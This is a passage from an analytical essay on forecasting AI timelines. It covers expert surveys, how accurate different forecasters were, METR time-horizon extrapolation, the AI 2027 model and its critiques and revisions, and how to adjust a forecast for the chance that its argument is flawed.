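The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to draw a full curve through those three points, then combine everyone's curves into one, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of some capability by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 80%. Their median is 20% but their average is 35%, so a report could give either number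 as the view of the group. (The wording of the questions matters too, and can shift the answers by ten years or more.)

Respondents to these surveys have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry, and concludes that the 352 respondents had judged the pace of the next six years about right overall. By contrast, the more than 1,000 researchers who answered the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of a Millennium problem, according to Todd. AI did so less than two years after the survey.

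Carlsmith's warning about forecasters who keep getting more worried also applies to forecasters whose predicted dates keep getting earlier. If experts expect next year's median forecast to give an earlier date, they should move their forecasts earlier now.

### Which forecasters were closest

Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

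Todd had taken a side in the debate he was judging, arguing in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he includes his own mistakes. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which AI passed a year early. AI 2027 did well in his comparison because events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

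He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, so many of his forecasts were halfway between. He also misread how test scores rise. When a score is low, equal amounts of progress tend to multiply it instead of adding a fixed number of points. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in one period, someone who expects two more points each time will forecast 12% after another four periods. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 64%. (It can't double for ever, because it has to level off before 100%.)

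Forecasters have sometimes been accurate over a single year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents to one survey gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were fairly close on tests of programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. It helped that some respondents had already seen a jump in performance that earlier respondents hadn't foreseen. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 had scored by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures.

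The company leaders' advantage may come from knowing about unreleased systems. They also have a reason to sound optimistic, because they need to attract investors and staff. Todd's correction, which multiplies their predicted timelines by up to three, is based on forecasts a few months ahead. If it also applied to longer forecasts, a leader's prediction of AGI in five years would mean five to 15 years, but nobody has yet been able to test it at that range.

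### Predictions that came too early

AI has a long history of premature predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in its American data rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, since it depended on hospitals replacing radiologists, but they are a poor test of whether AI could read scans better than radiologists.

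The Ledger also records three failed predictions for 2025 by heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce. Of the five predictions marked as settled in the Ledger by September 2026, only the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had come true.

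That looks much worse for the executives than Todd's comparison does, partly because the two treat delay differently. If an executive predicts something within six months and it takes 12, the Ledger counts the forecast as a miss, while Todd counts it as slightly too fast. A company that has to decide by a fixed date needs the Ledger's standard. Todd's is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare at all, because preparations for an event that comes six months late are rarely wasted.

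### Ability, use and economic effect

Hinton's mistake is a reason to score forecasts of what AI can do separately from forecasts of its use and economic effects. Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI found that forecasters underestimated progress on test scores but overestimated some other indicators, such as the growth of computing power.

The use of AI often lags behind its abilities because use depends on regulators, factories and customers. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. The two forecasts are close for 2030, but the expert expected more of the growth to come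 early. Mayland thinks such forecasts allow too little time for satisfying regulators in one city after another.

Forecasters have underestimated some kinds of use too. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In the survey for 2025, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Adoption is not slow for every technology, since people can start using software within minutes, while a hydrogen plant takes years to build.

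Forecasts of wider economic effects have been the most accurate so far. Most forecasters expected little change in total output or employment by 2026, and Todd finds that they were right. But while the effects are small, forecasters can be right just by predicting no change, so their accuracy is weak evidence that they would recognise the start of a large one. LEAP's panellists have also forecast that rapid AI progress could add ten years to life expectancy, and AI forecasters have not yet been able to check a prediction of this kind.

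### Which forecasts people remember

The Ledger's list has the same kind of bias as a list of famous futurists, because its editors choose the "loudest" predictions. Its success rate of one in five is therefore weak evidence about forecasts by people who don't seek publicity. Likewise, Simon's prediction is famous partly because it failed badly.

Advances that come sooner than expected are just as memorable, and after the Riemann proof it was easy to find quotations from people who had thought it far off. But people had singled out the problem before it was solved. Häggström notes that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters had also predicted dates for the proof, so the case is better evidence than a quotation found afterwards.

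Judging forecasts before their predicted dates have passed creates another bias. Suppose 20 well-calibrated forecasters each give a different event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a median date of 2040. By then, about four of the events will have happened, and those forecasts will look too late. None of the forecasts can look too early until after 2040. The bias runs the other way for predictions of early dates. An executive's promise of something by 2025 can fail publicly within a year, while a sceptic's forecast of 2060 can't be proved wrong for decades unless the event comes early.

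Questions about a quantity on a fixed date avoid this problem, because the answer can come out above or below the forecast. The tournament asked such questions about test scores and the price of hydrogen, and LEAP asked them about FrontierMath. Forecasts of AI's test scores were still mostly too low, so the bias towards early events can't be the whole explanation. But researchers tend to write questions about tests that AI companies are trying to pass, and progress on those may be faster than on work that nobody has turned into a test.

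The tournament's next set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

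## When forecasters share the data but not the model

Better data would not settle every disagreement about AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. To predict a date from past data, a forecaster needs a model, meaning a set of rules or equations for how the past continues into the future, and two careful forecasters can choose different models.

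### What a confidence band leaves out

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which values to use in a model whose form the forecaster accepts, such as whether a cost will fall by 8% or 12% a year. Model uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, such as whether the cost will keep falling by a steady percentage at all. The main mistake of American energy forecasters in the early 1970s was to assume that energy use would always grow in step with the economy, and they could have argued for years about the right economic growth rate without noticing it.

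Many AI forecasters express their uncertainty by running a simulation. They give each parameter a range of likely values, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates a date. After thousands of runs, the forecasters publish the middle 80% of the dates as a band. Every run uses the same equations, so the band reflects only uncertainty about the parameter values. If the equations are wrong, the true date can easily lie outside the band, and adding more runs doesn't correct the error.

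A forecaster can cover some model uncertainty by putting several equations into the simulation and giving each a probability. But she can include only the equations she has thought of, and she usually has to guess the probabilities. Farmer and Lafond could check their cost model against 53 technologies, while someone forecasting AI has only a few short trends to check against, all from the same industry.

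### From ten hours to a working year

METR's time horizons show how much the choice of equation matters. Suppose the best AI system can complete tasks that take a person 10 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will manage tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 200-fold, which takes 7.6 doublings. Reaching three working years takes 9.2 doublings.

With steady growth, the wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. But perhaps doublings get easier. If the first takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

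T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

| How the horizon grows | Wait for one working year | Wait for three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 31 months | 37 months |
| Doubles every 5.5 months | 42 months | 51 months |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 22 months | 25 months |

A simulation that assumed steady growth and varied only the doubling time, between 4 and 5.5 months, would give a range of 31 to 42 months for the working year. The 22-month answer is well below that range.

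This last kind of growth is called superexponential, meaning faster than any steady doubling. In this version the waiting times (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on) never add up to more than 40 months, so the curve reaches infinity at month 40. That makes the other choices matter less. Tripling the target adds six months if the doubling time stays at four months, but less than three if it keeps shrinking. Starting from one hour instead of ten adds 13 months with a steady doubling time and five with a shrinking one.

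Of these choices, the doubling time is the easiest to settle with data. METR (2026) estimated that since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 165 days on its original set of tasks and every 131 days on an enlarged set, or about 5.4 and 4.3 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. It might change more if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, but nobody outside METR can test for that bias.

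Measuring past growth doesn't show which growth rate will continue. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. A forecaster has to judge whether the faster recent pace will last.

The starting horizon is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. It is so wide because METR's tests had too few tasks that the system could not do. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR can reduce this uncertainty by adding longer tasks, and it added some in November 2026, but paying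 people to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

Forecasters want to know when AI could replace a software engineer or a researcher, but no one can measure in advance what time horizon that would require. Nobody has yet seen whether a system with a horizon of one working year could do it. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a new test in which METR asked AI systems to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its programming, a year-long horizon on checkable tasks may not be enough to replace an engineer or a researcher.

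The shape of the curve also mostly can't be determined from the data. Even counting in doublings assumes that each doubling is an equal step, which it may not be. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason not to assume that a doubling from six months to a year will be as hard as the doublings measured so far, or easier by any particular amount.

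### The model behind AI 2027

AI 2027 required all these choices. The scenario came with a model of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The model's main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

One version of the model extended METR's trend from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that the pace would stay steady, and a 10% chance that doublings would get slower. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. They then added a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the total to allow for AI's help with research.

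The authors preferred a more complicated version, "benchmarks and gaps". It started with the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. It then added the time needed to close several gaps between doing well on a test and doing the job, such as learning to handle much larger programs.

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes online under that name, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its strongest objection was to the superexponential curve, which under AI 2027's settings reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. Every AI 2027 run used the same 15-minute starting horizon and the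 same 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, so the forecast's band also left out some parameter uncertainty.

titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of AI's own help, but Jurkovic had separately estimated that this help sped up work on algorithms by only 3% to 30%. In the preferred version, the authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use it. They had entered the date by judgement instead.

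The most general objection was that too many different forecasts fit the same data. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable parameters, and found that they matched almost equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, that a forecaster could defend by giving plausible reasons to ignore certain data points. Depending on the curve and the target, a superhuman coder would arrive in under a year, in ten years or never.

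Lifland replied the same day, and the authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Their fuller reply, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, attributes most of the trouble with running the model backwards to a bug in the code. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. After all the fixes that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, Lifland's median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

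But the authors defended the superexponential curve, and Lifland said he should have given it a probability above 45%. He argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures length by how long people take. If such an AI arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. He also thinks very long tasks all depend on much the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task would need little more skill to do a two-thousand-year one.

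In reply to the Reddit user's nanosecond test, the authors say that doublings get easier as an AI becomes more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a good answer to the test, but it doesn't show that the curve is right.

The argument from infinite horizons establishes much less than the model assumes. titotal doubts that horizons would become infinite, because an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time. The original write-up also expressed doubt, since an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer. Even if Lifland is right that horizons would become infinite, their growth could stay close to steady until shortly before an AI with an infinite horizon arrives. Lifland estimated from his own experience how much easier successive doublings become. His answers implied that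 each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He says this isn't strong evidence but that there is little else to go on. This parameter can move the forecast by years, and it is based largely on one person's intuition about coding projects.

titotal and the authors also disagree about what to do with a model this weak. titotal's main worry was that people were basing life decisions on it. Lifland answers that they can't avoid relying on some timeline. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that it won't transform legal work soon, and he would rather people used a flawed model than no explicit estimate at all. In the comments on the critique, Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide collection of models, including ones in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027's very little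 weight. A collection covers more of the model uncertainty than any single member does, though somebody still has to choose the weights.

### A new model and new anchors

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), still uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will automate coding. It then estimates how quickly AI will match the best researchers' skill at choosing directions and experiments (their "taste"), and how fast AI will improve once it no longer needs human researchers.

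The group also changed how it modelled progress before that point. The old model inadvertently assumed that improvements to software never get harder to find. It also counted researchers' labour but not the computing power they need for experiments. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, these and other changes moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

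| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less benefit from AI's help with research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to the model, including a bug fix, rather than from new measurements. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Under the new model, the chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date is only 9%, down from 50%.

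The new model may have faults of its own, and the forecasters allow for them. The model's date for automated coding was late 2030, but Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found and training data might run short. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's forecast and was glad he had. When Kokotajlo assumed steady doublings instead of superexponential ones, his result moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of four months, however, even steady growth gave 2030.

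By August 2026 the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what horizon would let AI take over coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and that people strongly disagree about the shape of the curve. They added two other anchors for the forecast: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

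They extrapolate revenue in much the same way as time horizons. The simplest version, described in the December post, assumes that a leading AI company's revenue of about $20 billion a year keeps growing about fourfold annually, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group admits that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and it isn't clear what level of revenue would show that AGI had arrived.

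Coding uplift is their preferred anchor. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, with a doubling time of five months, and thought an AI that could replace human coders would mean an uplift of about 20. After subtracting 1 from each figure, the increase is from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that AI in May 2028.

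The date this method gives depends less on the threshold chosen for replacing human coders. Using the full model's threshold, an uplift of 32, moves the date by less than four months. With time horizons, Lifland's threshold was 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of more than two years at their doubling time. Uplift also has a clearer meaning, because it measures the effect the forecasters care about.

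But nobody is sure how large today's uplift is. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April 2026, employees reported an average uplift of 4. Kokotajlo's method gives 44 months instead of 21 if it starts from 1.04, and 13 months if it starts from 4. The uncertainty is still large, but more of it is now about something researchers can measure.

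METR has since studied a related quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole, with unusual access to Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check which interpretation fits best.

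Lifland and colleagues found that methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave quite similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would provide, because all three methods extrapolate fast growth at the same few companies and each supplies only one input to the same larger model. A mistake in the rest of that model would shift all three dates together.

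### Different questions, different dates

Forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are forecasting different events. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project changed its headline target from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder", which only has to replace a company's human coders. That standard is easier to meet, so comparing the two headline dates understates how much later the new model's forecasts are.

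Wording matters even more in surveys. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to full automation requiring the economy to adopt the technology as well as laboratories to invent it. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, which can happen before anyone automates them. If machines outperformed people at every task, it is hard to see what besides the cost of the machines would keep an occupation from being automatable for another 69 years.

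Many respondents probably pictured different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations", perhaps a list of tests for the first and a nurse or a judge for the second. The gap between the median forecasts for tasks and occupations is about five times as large as the change in the tasks forecast from the 2022 survey to the 2023 one.

Forecasts of the same event can change with the wording of the question. Some respondents were asked for the probability that the event would happen by a given year, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. A forecaster with a settled view could answer either question from the same probability curve. Sarma and colleagues report that framing differences like this can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one as they answered. A margin of error calculated from one version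 of the question doesn't include this variation.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

No forecaster can list every equation she has failed to consider, but she can estimate the chance that her argument is wrong and adjust her forecast. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how. They were concerned with reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A report like this gives the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. To get the probability a reader should believe, they use the formula

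P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where X is the event and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of some disaster at 0.1%. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 10% if it did. Her estimate should be

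0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595,

or about 0.6%, six times the report's figure. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The same correction lowers a very high estimate. If an argument gives an event a 95% chance, the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the event would again have a 10% chance in that case, the result is

0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.695,

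or about 70%.

For extremely small probabilities, the published number may hardly matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there were a one in a thousand chance that the reasoning was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was. The overall risk would then be one in a billion, whether the physicist had said 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

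The reader has to estimate the chance of a flaw, and Ord and colleagues suggest looking for it in three places. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculations may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues consider the usual division into parameter and model uncertainty too crude because it leaves out calculation errors and failures of the underlying theory. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance of being adequate given an adequate theory, and the calculations a 92% chance of being correct, the argument has about a 70% chance of being sound.

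Some records give a rough idea of how common flaws are. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of papers with flaws is at least that high, since most flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results.

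The figure for AI timelines should be higher than any of these. The first AI 2027 model had a bug in its calculations, and its equations left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The background theory is also unsettled, because it is still unclear whether the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete is a good measure of its ability to replace engineers.

The fallback number, P(X|not A), is usually the hardest to justify. It is the probability a forecaster would give the event if she learned that the argument was flawed and had to rely on everything else she knew. This differs from the chance that the argument's conclusion is false. She might use the base rate for similar events, a different argument, or the average view of people who hadn't relied on the flawed one. For a new technology, these can lead to very different estimates.

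The result can depend heavily on the choice of fallback. For the 0.1% risk, replacing the 10% fallback with 1% gives about 0.15%, while 50% gives about 2.6%, almost 18 times as much. For the 95% forecast, the same two fallbacks give about 67% and 82%. Someone who wants to make a remote danger look serious can simply choose a high fallback, so a reader should ask for both the number and the reasons behind it.

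Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two independent arguments both show that a danger is small, and each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. This calculation doesn't apply to two timelines that extend the same trend, because they aren't independent.

A flaw also doesn't necessarily make a forecast useless. When Lifland and his colleagues fixed their model, its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Suppose a reader in April 2025 had given the model a 50% chance of being seriously flawed, and had put the probability at 10% if it was. Averaging 55% and 10% would have given her 32.5%, close to the corrected figure, without her finding any bugs. These numbers are easy to choose in hindsight, though, and the corrected model could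 also be wrong. The adjustment should apply only to the model's output. Lifland's own forecast was already later than the model's because he had allowed for unknown mistakes, so adjusting it too would have counted the same doubt twice.

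## How forecasters check and revise their forecasts

Forecasters who can't be sure of their models can still compare the models' results with events and change their forecasts when the two don't match. Kokotajlo and colleagues have graded AI 2027 twice and revised their timelines several times.

### Grading AI 2027

Most predictions in AI 2027 are single figures without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. When the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in February 2026, it measured speed instead. For each quantitative prediction, the group estimated a pace multiplier, the actual rate of progress divided by the predicted rate. If a quantity doubles in eight months instead of the predicted six, the multiplier is 0.75. The group averaged the multipliers and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It judged most qualitative predictions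 to be on pace.

The group also used the multiplier to redate the rest of the scenario. In AI 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

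This method assumes that the later part of the scenario will be wrong by the same proportion as the earlier part. But the predictions for 2025 mostly extended past trends, while the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. Accurate predictions for 2025 support the trend lines but provide little evidence about that later acceleration.

The individual results varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario was furthest off on how much AI helps software research, which the group itself estimated at only 17% of the predicted level for that point. This was mainly because the group had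 lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

METR's time horizons were ahead of the forecast or behind it, depending on the comparison. They had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve published with the scenario. That curve contained an error.

The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. The group averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, then across the categories, and got between 58% and 66%. When it averaged the 15 predictions directly, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and averaging by category combines those seven into a single category with the same weight as any other.

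The group preferred the lower figure because it thinks what AI can do is a more important sign of progress than the computing power it uses. That choice is reasonable, and the group published both results. But a reader who sees only "65%" or only "84%" can't tell that the same data also produced the other figure.

### The risks of self-grading

People who grade their own forecasts can choose, after the fact, which predictions to include and how to read them. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded AI 2027 again and estimated that progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This time they left out older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. That makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it removed the SWE-bench miss along with some predictions that had done well, and nobody had set a rule for this in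 advance.

The largest miss in August was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey that Lifland and colleagues used. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader answered that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly meet people who are interested in AI. One of the group agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey. But he suggested that they could have left this category out, because AI doesn't improve any faster when the public notices it. That is a good reason to exclude it from an estimate of timelines, but the forecast is still a miss for the scenario, in which public opinion affects what governments do.

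Qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its description of how companies train AI to follow written principles was easy to get right because it was already true at publication. Claims about whether an AI is really aligned matter most to the ending of AI 2027, but a reader pointed out that they can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

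The authors recorded clear misses. In their scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the actual lead among American companies at zero to two months. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and by August 2026 they had seen no sign of this.

### Outside assessments

Independent graders have not settled the question either. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress only about a month behind the scenario, with every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. That delay means five months of predicted progress took six, or about 83% of the predicted pace. The verdict was also generous, because the SWE-bench prediction had still not come true by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%.

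The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed estimates to AI 2027's original timelines forecast and gave later dates than any other contributor. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists events that resemble the scenario, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Mythos model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Some of the parallels are loose. The update compares OpenBrain's sidelining of individual employees who sympathise with AI safety in the scenario to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist an entire company, Anthropic, for refusing to drop its restrictions on military use of its AI. The update's author says he can't measure how many of a story's details were right, and he moved his own date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

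An independent online tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. About a year after publication, it rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The 27 predictions rated confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict, so the success rate depends mostly on how one counts the other 22.

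In the tracker, risks seemed to arrive earlier than predicted and capabilities later. The main example is Mythos's discovery of thousands of serious software flaws. The tracker matched this event to a system that appears in the scenario in early 2027, which made it almost a year early. FutureSearch matched it to a passage about an earlier system in late 2025, which made it a few months late. Because the scenario is written as a story, two careful readers can match the same event to different passages, which weakens any conclusion about which kinds of prediction came true first.

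### Later, then earlier

The authors have moved their timelines both later and earlier. They moved them later during 2025, and FutureSearch notes that the timelines had come close to its own date of 2032 by January 2026, then "snapped back" in April.

These are the median dates that the two main forecasters gave in 2026 for an automated coder, the AI that could replace a company's human coders:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
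|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had improved its tests and new models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With steady four-month doublings, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, but it was a judgement that none of METR's measurements could settle.

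In August the dates moved slightly earlier, as new methods based on revenue and coding uplift gave similar results to the old one. The 80% ranges that Lifland and colleagues published for each forecaster were still very wide. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

They also clarified that their dates assumed AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, some had allowed for slowdowns caused by governments and others had not, so part of the earlier disagreement may have been about politics. The condition makes the forecast clearer but harder to check, because if governments slow AI development and the date passes, nobody will know whether the forecast would have been right.

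The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. By their definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

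A superhuman researcher is a harder target than an automated coder, because it also has to choose which ideas to pursue and interpret the results. Kokotajlo gave the researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 in August, but his November date for it was in 2027. Comparing that November date with his August date for the coder hides the change, because both are in 2027. Lifland's view changed even more. In August his median for the coder was January 2030, and three months later he thought the researcher would probably arrive at least two years before that.

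### METR's estimate

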